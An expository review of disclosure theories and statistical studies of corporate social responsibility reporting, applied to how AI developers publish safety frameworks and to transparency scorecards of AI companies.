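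In *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling*, Boxenbaum warns of a related mistake. Many researchers have treated similarity between organisations as the cause of a practice spreading, when it is a possible result.

The safety frameworks that Zhu collected have the same basic parts, but many of the developers had made the same promise in the Seoul commitments, so the similarity may not come from copying. Stronger evidence of copying would be an unusual test or phrase that appeared in one company's framework and soon afterwards in a rival's, when no rule or shared promise required it.

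### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain how an organisation can display a policy without following it. They argue that organisations adopt departments, programmes and written rules because courts, professions and public opinion see them as signs of responsible management, whether or not these measures improve the work. A No Smoking sign, for example, helps protect an organisation from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

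Written rules often conflict with daily work, and close inspection would create a record of the conflict. Organisations therefore separate the rules from the work, a practice called decoupling. Managers make goals vague, delegate to professionals and avoid measuring results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. Outsiders often go along with this. Accrediting agencies and government bodies may accept credentials and vague goals at face value because this is more stable than relying on inspection.

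In the AI example, the regulator and the bank may check only that the developer has a safety framework. The framework can then stay on the website without affecting when engineers launch models. Researchers who try to repeat the developer's tests are more likely to notice a problem.

Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where output is hard to judge. They point out that customers and governments can inspect a car, but nobody can discredit a high school graduate as easily. Protection against catastrophic risk is more like education in this respect, because a customer can spot an AI model's wrong answer but cannot observe a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

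Decoupling need not involve dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan stress that committed staff often get the work done informally, so an AI company might ignore its written procedure and still test its models well. They also predict that such organisations will try to minimise inspection. Anthropic's decision to let a METR staff member attack its monitoring systems does not fit this prediction well, although a company that invites an inspector can still limit what the inspector sees.

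Zhu tested the idea on revisions to AI safety frameworks. The rival explanation was structural secrecy, Diane Vaughan's term for how specialisation prevents any part of an organisation from seeing the whole. Structural secrecy could explain why companies' accounts of their revisions are incomplete, but not why they would omit unflattering changes more often than flattering ones. Under Zhu's strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened or removed a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one.

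This result is only indirect evidence for decoupling. It comes from comparing a policy with the company's description of how the policy changed, so it does not show whether staff followed the policy. As Zhu acknowledges, the people who write these accounts may also just be keen to promote new measures.

### Do good or poor performers disclose more?

In the economic models, poor performers tend to stay silent. Under legitimacy theory, they have more reason to publish because they face more criticism. According to Cho and Patten (2007), in *The role of environmental disclosures as tools of legitimacy*, the theory predicts that these companies will publish positive information or information that offsets their poor record.

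Both predictions can be right if they concern different kinds of information. Suppose one developer's safeguards fail on 2% of dangerous requests and another's fail on 20%. The safer developer publishes its failure rate. The other, under attack in the press, publishes thirty pages about its principles and research grants. A study would find that poor performers disclose more if it counted pages, but less if it counted test results.

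Since 1980, researchers in environmental accounting have compared companies' disclosures with their pollution and other measures of performance. Cho and colleagues report that the earliest studies, with samples of 26 to 50 companies, found no significant relationship. In 2002, Patten compared the annual reports of 131 American firms with their toxic releases and found that, after controlling for size and industry, firms with higher releases disclosed more.

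In *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008) found instead that firms with better environmental performance disclosed more. They studied 191 firms in the five most polluting American industries and counted only discretionary disclosures. They scored the firms' environmental and social responsibility reports against an index based on the Global Reporting Initiative, a set of guidelines for sustainability reporting.

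This supports the economic models, but Clarkson and colleagues also found signs of "legitimization" that those models could not explain. According to Sustainability Reports' *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most*, a news item about the study, companies shamed by bad press tended to disclose more "soft" information that was hard to verify. In a 2011 study of 51 Australian mining and manufacturing firms, Clarkson and other co-authors found that worse performers disclosed more.

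Cho and colleagues combined the results of 16 studies covering 2,672 companies. The average correlation between environmental performance and disclosure was about 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and stayed close to zero as they added newer studies.

That average may hide real relationships in opposite directions. On the standard test Cho and colleagues use, the results varied more than five times as much as chance would produce. They also calculate that chance explains all the variation, which is hard to reconcile with the test.

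The relationship may also be U-shaped, with the best and worst performers disclosing more than those in the middle. Two studies reviewed by Cho and colleagues found this pattern, one among 363 American firms and the other among 533 listed Chinese companies. It could produce an average correlation near zero because the two sides of the U would cancel out.

Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, a critical review, examines whether inconsistent measures of performance explain the contradictory findings. *Corporate environmental sustainability disclosures and environmental risk* separates performance from public pressure. It found that among large American companies in polluting sectors, disclosure increased with exposure to pressure and was unrelated to performance. However, the study measured exposure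 using the companies' own risk reporting, and a company that writes a lot about environmental risks may just write more about the environment overall.

Poor performers also have to weigh different kinds of pressure. Marquis and Toffel note in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* that some firms respond to demands for environmental reports with selective disclosure. Kim and Cheng's *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) finds support among American listed firms for a different explanation, that poor performers' choices depend on how financially important the information is.

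Comparing disclosure with actual safety is harder for researchers who study AI, because they have no agreed measure of safety equivalent to tonnes of toxic waste. Scores based on what developers publish cannot serve as that measure, because they also measure disclosure.

### Can legitimacy explain any result?

One objection to legitimacy theory is that it can explain any outcome. A company that publishes a report after an accident can be described as repairing its legitimacy, and one that stays silent can be described as avoiding attention. Cho and colleagues use legitimacy to explain both sides of the U-shape, suggesting that clean companies disclose to build legitimacy and polluters disclose to keep it.

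The theory also has a mixed record when it does make a definite prediction. *Voluntary social reporting in three FTSE sectors* followed five British companies from 1975 to 1997, in sectors chosen because the public might regard them as sinful to different degrees. Legitimacy theory seemed to explain disclosure in some cases but not in others.

Alciatore and Callaway Dee (2006), in *Environmental Disclosures in the Oil and Gas Industry*, found that oil companies disclosed more environmental information during the 1990s as regulatory pressure increased, which fits legitimacy theory. But the companies that disclosed the most in 1989 generally still disclosed more than the others in 1998. A common threat can explain the industry-wide increase, but not these lasting differences between companies.

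Defenders of the theory have tried to make it more specific. *Environmental disclosures in the annual report* examines whether companies choose different tactics to gain, maintain or repair legitimacy. Interviews with senior staff at three large Australian companies supported the theory, but interviews are better evidence of how managers think than of what their companies publish.

A more convincing reply is to state in advance which audience threatens the company and predict what the company will publish in response. *The BP Oil Spill* shows how investors' reactions can help distinguish the theories. If voluntary disclosures contain useful information, companies with better disclosures before the spill should have lost less market value, because investors would expect them to adapt to new rules more cheaply. If the disclosures were only an attempt to manipulate opinion, informed investors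 would have no such reason to favour those companies.

The table lists comparable predictions for AI developers. More than one account may be correct, since a company can copy a rival's format to satisfy a regulator and still publish only its good results.

| Account | When disclosure should increase | Which developers should disclose more | What they should publish | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
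| Economic models | When publishing costs less or customers value safety more | Those with good results | Results that readers can check | Developers often publish poor results without a legal duty |
| Legitimacy theory | After a threat, including one that a rival caused | Those that face the most criticism | Reassurance and offsetting good news | Developers under attack publish no more than before |
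| Audience account | When a developer comes to depend on an audience that asks for evidence | Those whose important audiences ask for it | Documents in that audience's language, format and channel | New foreign customers ask for evidence, but developers send them nothing new |
| Imitation | After a respected peer publishes | Those with close ties to peers that publish, whatever their own risks | The same headings and tests as their peers | Documents differ according to each model's risks |
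| Decoupling | When audiences expect a policy but do not inspect the work | Those whose audiences check only that a policy exists | Broad policies with few results | Developers invite thorough inspection and keep costly promises |

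## Statistical studies of social responsibility reporting

Researchers have tested several of these ideas on ordinary listed companies, such as steelmakers, banks and railways, because thousands of them publish reports on corporate social responsibility (CSR). CSR includes a company's environmental record, treatment of workers and charitable giving. With samples this large, researchers can compare companies with many foreign shareholders to those with few, while holding size and industry constant.

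Most of the studies use regression, which estimates how an outcome differs between companies that differ in one trait but are alike in the other measured traits. It cannot adjust for unmeasured traits. If unusually open managers seek foreign investors and write long reports, a regression will link foreign investors to long reports even if the investors never asked for them.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Some score what a company publishes, while others use a rating agency's view of how well it behaves. Only the first measures disclosure, although the two overlap because agencies rely heavily on what companies tell them.

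### Foreign owners and foreign listings

Roszaini Haniffa and Terence Cooke scored the social disclosures in the annual reports of 139 Malaysian companies for 1996 and 2002. They reported in 2005 that companies with more foreign shareholders disclosed more, as did companies listed on more than one stock exchange. They took this as a sign that Malaysian companies used social disclosure to keep foreign capital coming in. Companies whose boards had a majority of Malay directors also disclosed more, so domestic politics and culture mattered too.

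Won Yong Oh, Young Kyun Chang and Aleksey Martynov reported a similar pattern in 2011 for 118 large Korean companies. Those with more foreign and institutional shareholders had higher CSR ratings, while those whose top managers held more of the shares had lower ones. The second result is interesting for AI because founders control several developers, but a senior manager's stake in a Korean conglomerate differs from a founder's voting control. The study also measured ratings rather than what the companies published.

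A company can also sell its shares on an exchange outside its home country, which is called cross-listing. In 2016 Narjess Boubakri and colleagues compared companies from many countries and found that those cross-listed in the United States had better corporate social responsibility (CSR) ratings than those that were not. A cross-listed company has foreign shareholders, but it also has a foreign securities regulator and may face foreign lawsuits, so it is hard to tell from the comparison which of these matters.

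All three studies have trouble establishing the direction of causation. Foreign investors tend to buy shares in large companies that they can read about, and a company with poor records may be unable to complete the paperwork for an American listing. Disclosure could therefore attract foreign capital rather than result from it.

Alexander Dyck and three co-authors tried to deal with this problem in a 2019 study of companies in 41 countries. They found that companies with more institutional shareholders improved their environmental and social performance more after events that showed investors its financial value. Investors raised performance only if they came from countries with a strong public belief in the importance of environmental and social issues.

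"Foreign ownership" is a crude measure because it groups together investors with different aims. A sovereign fund that wants a return and a pension fund whose members care about pollution are both foreign owners, but only the pension fund is likely to ask for a pollution report.

### Selective disclosure in 45 countries

In the largest study of foreign exposure, Marquis and Toffel, later joined by Yanhua Zhou, examined 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They asked whether each company disclosed the facts that mattered most, which is a better question than how much it published.

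They used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates the environmental damage companies cause. For each company, Trucost lists the pollutants and resources relevant to its industries and puts a price on the damage from each. Marquis and Toffel then calculated two ratios:

- the absolute disclosure ratio, which is the share of relevant indicators for which the company publishes a worldwide figure;
- the weighted disclosure ratio, which is the share of the company's total environmental damage that those published indicators account for.

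Selective disclosure is the absolute ratio minus the weighted ratio. In Marquis and Toffel's example, a railway company has 27 relevant pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, so its absolute ratio is 0.81. Those 22 cause only 51% of its damage, so its weighted ratio is 0.51 and its selective disclosure score is 0.30. A reader would probably think the company very open, although the five pollutants it left out cause almost half the damage.

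The score can be negative, as when a cement producer publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions, which are one indicator out of many but account for most of its damage. A company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything. Marquis and Toffel repeated the analysis without the companies that published nothing and got nearly identical results.

#### Foreign listings and foreign sales

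Companies with a foreign listing had an average selective disclosure score of −0.106, against −0.051 for the others. An earlier version of the paper reports that companies without a foreign listing had nearly twice as much selective disclosure. That exaggerates the result, because both averages are negative and a ratio means little on a scale with zero in the middle. The difference of 0.055 is real but modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely companies' scores are spread.

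The evidence on foreign sales is much weaker. The regression predicts that a company with all its sales abroad would score only 0.019 lower than an otherwise identical company with none, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Marquis and Toffel were missing at least some years of foreign sales figures for 3,224 of the 4,750 companies. They filled the gaps with a standard statistical adjustment, and others gave similar results, but none can recover the missing figures.

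They also wanted to measure conditions in the countries where each company made its sales, but could not find the data. A company that sold mainly to countries with active environmental groups therefore counted the same as one that sold to countries with none. If the audience account is right, treating these companies alike would make any effect of foreign sales look smaller.

Marquis and Toffel explain the listing result through norms. Foreign exchanges often demand more openness about accounts, boards and owners, and managers who get used to this may come to see openness as normal in areas the exchange does not regulate. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that lawyers advise a company not to leave out a major pollutant once foreign shareholders can sue. Because the study mainly compares different companies, it also cannot rule out that companies that were already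 more open chose to list abroad.

#### Scrutiny of the worst polluters

The most surprising result in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) is that companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. An increase of one standard deviation in damage was associated with a fall of 0.44 standard deviations in the selective disclosure score. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou attribute this to scrutiny. Poor performers have more to gain from a flattering report, but regulators and campaigners watch them more closely and are more likely to catch them. Selective disclosure was also especially low among poor performers with foreign listings.

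Neither the number of environmental groups per head nor the strength of civil liberties had a significant effect on companies in general, but both strengthened the pattern among heavy polluters, as the scrutiny account predicts. Companies in more globalised countries also disclosed less selectively, by 0.46 standard deviations for each standard deviation of globalisation. This result disappeared under one alternative way of handling missing data, but that method ignored the grouping of companies within countries, so the check isn't conclusive.

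The result on polluters has a further problem. Trucost estimates much of a company's damage from its revenue in each industry and the average pollution of that industry. A high figure therefore often means that the company is large and makes steel or cement, not that it is dirtier than its competitors. Greenhouse gases cause most of the damage in such energy-intensive industries, and companies often publish those emissions anyway. A cement maker may get a good score simply because the figure everyone expects it to publish also covers most of its damage. The regression controls for size and broad industry, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

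Even if the scrutiny account is correct, it predicts which information companies publish, not how much. A polluter that publishes one important figure counts as less selective than a railway that publishes 22 less important ones.

### State ownership, political appointments and official approval

Much of the evidence on state ties comes from China, because state-owned and private companies there trade on the same exchanges and the government has openly encouraged both to report. In 2014 Christopher Marquis and Cuili Qian published a study of every CSR report that China's roughly 1,600 listed companies issued between 2006 and 2009. They examined whether the reports were substantive or merely symbolic, and treated state ownership and executives' seats on political councils as separate kinds of dependence on the government.

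#### State ownership

Marquis and Qian argued that private companies have more reason than state-owned ones to respond when the government signals that it wants reports. A state-owned company already has a strong claim to government support, and officials can ask its managers for information directly, whereas a private company has to earn officials' goodwill and can do so partly by publishing a report. The study's results generally supported their predictions.

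State ownership may have a different effect once reporting becomes compulsory. Liu and Tian (2021), in *Mandatory CSR disclosure, monitoring and investment efficiency*, studied companies that had to publish CSR reports after 2008. These companies wasted less money on poor investments than before, especially on projects they should not have started, and the improvement was larger among state-owned companies. State ownership may give a company less reason to volunteer a report but more reason to act on one it has to write. This is only a possible way to reconcile the two studies, which measure different outcomes in different years.

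#### Political appointments and endorsement

An executive with a seat on a political council has a personal reason to please officials, even if the state owns none of the company. Some ways of pleasing them cost the company less than others. Luo and Wang report in *When corporate social responsibility is mostly for show* (2020) that politically endorsed companies in emerging markets often choose philanthropy over greener practices. A donation is easy for an official to notice and praise, whereas cleaner production may require new equipment and reduce output.

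A political tie can thus increase one kind of responsible conduct without increasing another. A study that combined donations and pollution into a single CSR score might find no effect or a positive one, depending on how it weighted them.

Marquis and Qian also found that companies were more likely to support their reports with real activity where the government was more likely to monitor them, so political dependence did not always lead to empty reports. This finding fits Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling.

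#### Dependence on approval

A company may need permits, land or loans from several levels of government that want different things. Luo, Wang and Zhang (2017), in *Whose Call to Answer*, studied this problem in China, where the central government encouraged CSR reporting while some provinces prioritized economic growth. A frank report on pollution might please the central government but displease provincial officials who need the company's factory to expand.

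According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the sample contained about 2,000 listed companies from 2008 to 2011, of which 584 issued reports. Companies in provinces that gave high priority to growth published lower-quality reports. Large companies with links to the central government reported sooner and produced better reports in provinces that gave growth less priority. In provinces that gave it more priority, they still reported early, but their reports were worse.

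Luo and colleagues see early but poor reports as a compromise, in which companies publish early to show obedience to the central government and disclose little to avoid trouble with the province. On average, companies in the two kinds of province published at about the same time, so a researcher who recorded only whether and when each company reported would have found little difference between them.

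The study has two weaknesses. It could measure report quality only for the companies that reported, which are a minority of the sample and probably not typical. Provinces that push growth hardest may also have fewer experienced consultants and less demanding local media, and either could lead to weak reports without any conflict between officials.

Qian, Tilt and Zhu (2024), in *Social and environmental reporting in China*, reach a similar conclusion about local government. They find that a local government's power to oversee reporting depends on how much it prioritises economic development and on its political and geographical connections with the central government. They therefore doubt that instructions from the central government are enough, and suggest that it should do more to reconcile the interests of different provinces.

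None of these studies isolates the dependence that matters most for a Chinese chatbot, the need for a particular agency's approval before launch. A provincial government's enthusiasm for growth affects every company in the province, whereas an agency can delay a single product until it gets the documents it wants.

### China's 2008 reporting mandate

The studies so far mostly compare companies that differ by choice. A new legal duty can provide stronger evidence because it changes what some companies must do but not others. In 2008 China's two stock exchanges introduced such a duty. According to HKUST's *CSR when companies pay and society benefits* (2019), it applied to companies in the Shanghai exchange's Corporate Governance Index and in the Shenzhen 100 Index. They had to publish a CSR report but did not have to spend anything on social responsibility.

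Economists often analyse a change like this with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much an outcome changed among the companies under the new rule, then subtract the change among companies outside it. The table gives an example with invented profit margins.

| Group | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that must report | 6.0% | 5.0% | −1.0 points |
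| Other companies | 5.0% | 4.6% | −0.4 points |
| Estimated effect of the rule | | | −0.6 points |

The other companies' figures suggest that 0.4 points of the one-point fall would have happened without the rule, perhaps because of a weak economy. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the rule's effect by attributing the full point to it. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method relies on the assumption that they would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

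#### Profits and pollution

*The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities* (Chen, Hung and Wang, 2018) applied this method to Chinese companies from 2006 to 2011. Profitability fell among the companies that had to report, compared with those that did not. Industrial wastewater and sulphur dioxide emissions also fell in the cities that the mandate affected most.

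The combination suggests that the companies paid to become cleaner. HKUST explains that the reports made the companies' conduct more visible to government watchdogs, campaign groups and other outsiders, who could then press them to do more. Shareholders paid for changes that benefited residents. Voluntary disclosure would probably have fallen short here, because a company that thinks only of its share price has no reason to publish figures that will lead to expensive demands.

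The assumption behind the method may not fully hold here. The rule covered large companies and companies with a reputation for good governance, and it came during the world financial crisis. If big exporters suffered more than small domestic firms, their profits would have fallen further even without a reporting duty. The pollution result also concerns cities, not individual companies. China had a national target to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2010, and officials may have pushed hardest for cuts in the industrial cities where many of the large listed companies were based.

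The Shanghai rule also covered companies with shares listed overseas, which complicates research on foreign exposure. If these companies reported more than others after 2008, the reason could be their foreign investors or the rule itself.

#### Other changes in conduct

Several researchers have used the same mandate to study other outcomes. Wang, Cao and Ye (2018), in *Mandatory Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Reporting and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that companies under the mandate did less earnings management (using accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier than they are). The change was larger among companies followed by fewer financial analysts, where an extra source of information should matter most. Companies that still inflated their profits became more likely to be caught.

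This finding complicates the one about profitability. If companies had been exaggerating their profits and then exaggerated less, their reported profits would fall even if their businesses were doing just as well. More honest reporting could therefore explain part of the fall in profitability that Chen and colleagues measured. Liu and Tian's result also complicates the profitability finding, since a company that wastes less on bad projects should eventually earn more.

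Together, these studies suggest that a reporting rule changed much more than companies' reports. But they all depend on the same companies and the same date. If some other event in 2008 affected large, well-governed companies differently than other companies, it could produce several of these results, so the three papers are weaker evidence than papers on three separate mandates would be.

#### Effort moves to what the law counts

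A later Chinese rule, which had a less welcome effect, required some listed companies to report their contributions to the government's campaign against poverty. According to *Does Disclosure Mandate Affect Firms Contribution to Poverty Alleviation*, a 2026 conference paper, the disclosure included a standardised table of figures and a discussion of the company's spending and activities and the counties it had supported.

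In *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure*, Jiang, Kang and colleagues used difference-in-differences to study the effects of requiring companies to report on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Companies under the disclosure rule spent significantly more on fighting poverty, but they also polluted more. The rise in pollution was concentrated among companies that were short of money or faced fierce competition.

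A likely explanation is that these companies had a limited budget for good works and moved it to the item officials had asked about. The new rule only showed them which number the government was watching. It did not reduce what they had to disclose about pollution, because they already had to report on general ESG matters.

The 2026 paper argues that political factors often outweigh economic ones in how Chinese companies respond to disclosure rules. In a market-led economy, a mandate works mainly by helping investors and other outsiders monitor the company. In China, the company may read the same mandate as a statement of what the state wants. A rule that changed conduct in China may therefore not do the same in California.

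### The European reporting directive

A 2014 EU directive required large public-interest companies (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) with more than 500 employees to report on environmental, social and employee matters, human rights and corruption. The first reports covered the 2017 financial year. A company without a policy on one of these subjects could say so and explain why.

In a 2022 paper, Peter Fiechter, Jörg-Markus Hitz and Nico Lehmann studied the directive's effects by comparing European companies with similar American ones. The European companies increased their CSR activities, and the increase was concentrated among those that had previously done and reported little. The result agrees with the Chinese evidence that reporting duties can change conduct, even though European companies depend less on official favour than Chinese ones.

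European companies also began to change before the directive took effect. Managers knew what they would have to report and presumably wanted good results to show in the first report. A researcher who treated the start of 2017 as the dividing line would have counted some of the improvement in the "before" period and underestimated the directive's effect.

The comparison is still open to doubt. The Paris climate agreement of 2015 may have affected European managers more than American ones, and CSR ratings depend partly on companies' own reports. A company that started to describe its existing recycling programme could therefore appear to have started recycling. Chen and colleagues' data on wastewater and sulphur dioxide are better in this respect, because reporting more does not by itself reduce pollution.

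### What transfers to AI developers

The main obstacle to repeating this research on AI is that there are only a few dozen frontier developers. Marquis and Toffel found a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between companies with and without a foreign listing. A researcher would need about 550 companies, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual level of statistical significance. With 30 companies split equally, the gap would have to be about four times as large for the same chance of detection.

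Because the sample is so small, we would learn very little from a study of AI developers that found no effect of foreign exposure. A statistically significant effect would also deserve some suspicion, since only an unusually large estimate could reach significance, and chance produces some of those.

The factors are also harder to separate among frontier AI developers. The CSR studies cover thousands of companies, including some state-owned ones that sell abroad and some private ones that don't, so a regression can separate ownership from exports. Frontier developers are mostly American or Chinese, and the two groups differ in law, language, investors and official approval. If American developers disclose more than Chinese ones, statistical adjustment can't show which of these differences is responsible. Comparing developers within one country avoids part of the problem but makes the sample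 even smaller.

Many AI developers are privately held, so the studies of foreign listings do not directly apply to them. A foreign venture capital fund can ask for a confidential briefing instead of a published report.

Pollution and catastrophic AI risk both fall largely on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, which makes the pollution studies more relevant than those on earnings or investment. But AI safety has no equivalent of tonnes of sulphur dioxide, so a study like Chen and colleagues' would need another measure of conduct, such as how often outside testers break a model's safeguards.

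New AI laws will not provide such clean natural experiments either. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only above a revenue threshold, so companies on either side could be compared in principle, but both groups are small, and the companies below the threshold have smaller budgets and often weaker models. The European experience also suggests looking for changes from when a rule becomes likely, not only from when it takes effect.

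The measure of selective disclosure may be the most useful thing to borrow. Suppose a developer publishes results for eight of ten relevant kinds of safety test but leaves out biological weapons and hacking, to which experts assign 60% of the total risk. Its absolute ratio, a simple count, is 0.8 and its weighted ratio is 0.4, so its selective disclosure score is the difference, 0.4.

The weights are hard to set. Trucost could use academic estimates of the damage from a tonne of each pollutant, but experts disagree widely about the danger from a model that can help with virology. A researcher could calculate the score under several sets of weights and see whether the ranking of developers changes. The researcher would also have to report how much each developer publishes, because a developer that published nothing would score zero and otherwise look as honest as one that disclosed everything.

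Luo and colleagues' findings suggest recording the date of a safety framework separately from its quality, particularly for developers that answer to more than one authority. The poverty rule suggests also tracking what developers stop doing. For example, a developer with a small safety team might move staff from bias testing to the catastrophic-risk assessments that SB 53 covers. Its published summaries would then improve while its other testing got worse.

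## Scorecards of AI developers and the company traits linked to higher scores

There are too few AI developers for the regressions that researchers run on thousands of listed companies, so researchers read what each developer publishes, score it by hand and compare group averages. Three such scorecards, with results from 2025, cover 12 to 16 companies each. Their results differ on which traits go with openness, partly because they measure different things.

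### How documents become a score

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments on AI, which seven companies signed at once and nine more signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies in four steps:

1. They split each commitment into yes-or-no questions, called indicators, 30 in all. The commitment on public reporting became seven indicators, one of which is whether the company reports its safety evaluations.
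2. They collected documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, such as model cards, blog posts and policies. They ignored leaks and press reports.
3. Two researchers answered every question separately, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or 76%.
4. They counted each company's yes answers and divided by 30.

A "no" means only that the scorers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, so a company could keep most of its promises in private and still score badly.

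The commitment on labelling AI-generated audio and images has the highest average score, 92%, largely because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks without having to label anything. Excluding its four indicators would lower the overall average from 53% across all 30 indicators to 47%.

The scores also depend on the weights. Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting has seven-thirtieths of the weight and rewards for outsiders who find flaws have two-thirtieths. If each commitment counted equally instead, the average score would be 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google.

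### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

The study's text and data differ on two of those ten companies. The text gives Palantir and Scale AI 36.7% each, but the table of individual answers gives them 46.7% and 40%, and only the table's figures reproduce the group averages. Palantir's ten-point gap comes from the three indicators on protecting model weights, where it gets no credit in the text but full marks in the table. The top six are the same either way.

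If scores were unrelated to membership, the chance that the six members would be the six highest scorers would be 1 in 8,008, the number of ways to choose six companies out of 16. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, even though Wang and colleagues could have noticed some other grouping instead.

This does not show that membership made these companies more open. The six members are among the richest developers and build some of the most advanced models, so they have more staff to write documents and more reason to expect questions. All six also signed the commitments in the first round.

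Inflection is the only company that helps to separate early signing from Forum membership, because it signed in the first round without belonging to the Forum, and no Forum member signed late. It scored 36.7%, slightly below the 41.1% average of the nine companies that signed later, which suggests that early signing alone does not explain the gap. But Inflection is unusual, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, which may have left few people to write safety documents.

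The scoring also slightly favors Forum members. One indicator is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information on risks, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for it largely on the basis of Forum membership. Removing this indicator narrows the gap between members and non-members only from 34 points to 32.

The public reporting indicators are more relevant to disclosure than the total score, and on these the Forum's members and the other companies overlap. IBM and Nvidia, both outside the Forum, satisfied six of the seven indicators, as many as Google and Amazon and one more than OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. However, five of the six members (all except Microsoft) and none of the ten other companies reported safety evaluations, which is the indicator closest to safety disclosure.

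This may reflect the companies' products more than the Forum itself. Several of the ten mainly build software on other developers' models, and Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that the same commitments suit every signatory. A company without a frontier model has fewer dangerous capabilities to test, so Forum membership could simply indicate that a company has one.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

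*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power behind a company's flagship model, the model itself, and how people use it after release. Only ten are in the two categories on the model's risks and built-in safeguards, so the total score measures general openness more than safety disclosure.

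The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, when the questions were different. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two smaller companies that sell to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

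The table splits these 13 scores by seven company traits. Its last column repeats each comparison without IBM to show how much the results depend on that one company.

| Trait | Companies with the trait | Their average | Average of the others | Gap | Gap without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses | 4 | 68.0 | 28.6 | +39.4 | +30.4 |
| Wrote its own answers for the Index | 7 | 54.1 | 25.0 | +29.1 | +22.3 |
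| Releases its flagship model's weights | 5 | 50.0 | 34.9 | +15.1 | +3.9 |
| Signed the EU Code of Practice, at least in part | 8 | 45.0 | 33.8 | +11.2 | +4.1 |
| Listed on a stock exchange | 5 | 46.4 | 37.1 | +9.3 | −2.9 |
| Headquartered in the United States | 9 | 43.0 | 35.5 | +7.5 | +1.0 |
| Belongs to the Frontier Model Forum | 5 | 38.4 | 42.1 | −3.7 | +3.8 |

Without IBM, the gaps for open weights, the EU Code and American headquarters shrink to about four points or less, and the gap for Forum membership reverses. The gap for stock exchange listing, the trait most directly related to ownership, also reverses, so that listed companies look slightly less open than private ones instead of more open. The Index therefore offers almost no evidence that ownership makes companies more or less open.

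#### Business customers

The gap for business customers is the largest, and it remains when IBM is excluded. Wan and colleagues put a company in this group if it sells programmers access to its flagship model but has no consumer app. The group consists of IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon. Four companies picked at random from the 13 would average 68 or more only about once in 240 draws. Even with seven traits in the table, one result that unusual is fairly unlikely to be luck.

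Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. IBM appeals to this concern in advertising its Granite models, warning about rival models trained on pirated data. The audience account predicts this pattern, since a bank has more power to demand answers than an individual chatbot user.

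But the three top scorers may also have fewer valuable secrets to protect. IBM put the total cost of its Granite model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7 million to $8 million. These are small models by the industry's standards, and their details would be of little use to a rival building frontier models. IBM and Writer therefore probably give up less of a competitive advantage by disclosing than OpenAI or Google would.

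Amazon helps to distinguish the two explanations because it sells to businesses but also competes with the largest developers. If customers' demands were the main cause, Amazon should resemble IBM. Instead, it scored 39, close to Google's 41, and Amazon and Google received the same mark on 82 of the 100 indicators. This favours the cost explanation, though the evidence comes from a single company.

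Companies' own reasons for withholding information also fit the cost explanation. Anthropic's entry has the same statement for 27 indicators, that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects the company's competitive advantage. Google gives more specific reasons, such as that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods and attackers find weaknesses. Companies have an interest in making secrecy sound necessary, so these statements are weak evidence on their own. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on data, computing and other inputs, so at least one company was able to disclose this information.

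#### Open weights, the EU Code and headquarters

Among companies that release their models' weights, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30, which is below the mean for closed developers. DeepSeek releases its model's weights but says little about how it made or tested the model.

Signatories of the EU Code of Practice scored 11 points more than the other companies, but the Code cannot have caused much of this difference. It appeared midway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues believe it had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. (One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code.) Companies that were already more open may have found it easier to sign.

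Seven of the nine American companies signed at least part of the Code, but only one of the other four did, the French company Mistral. This makes the score gap between signers and non-signers hard to separate from the gap between American and other companies. Mistral, the only company in the Index based in the EU, scored lowest of those that signed the whole Code.

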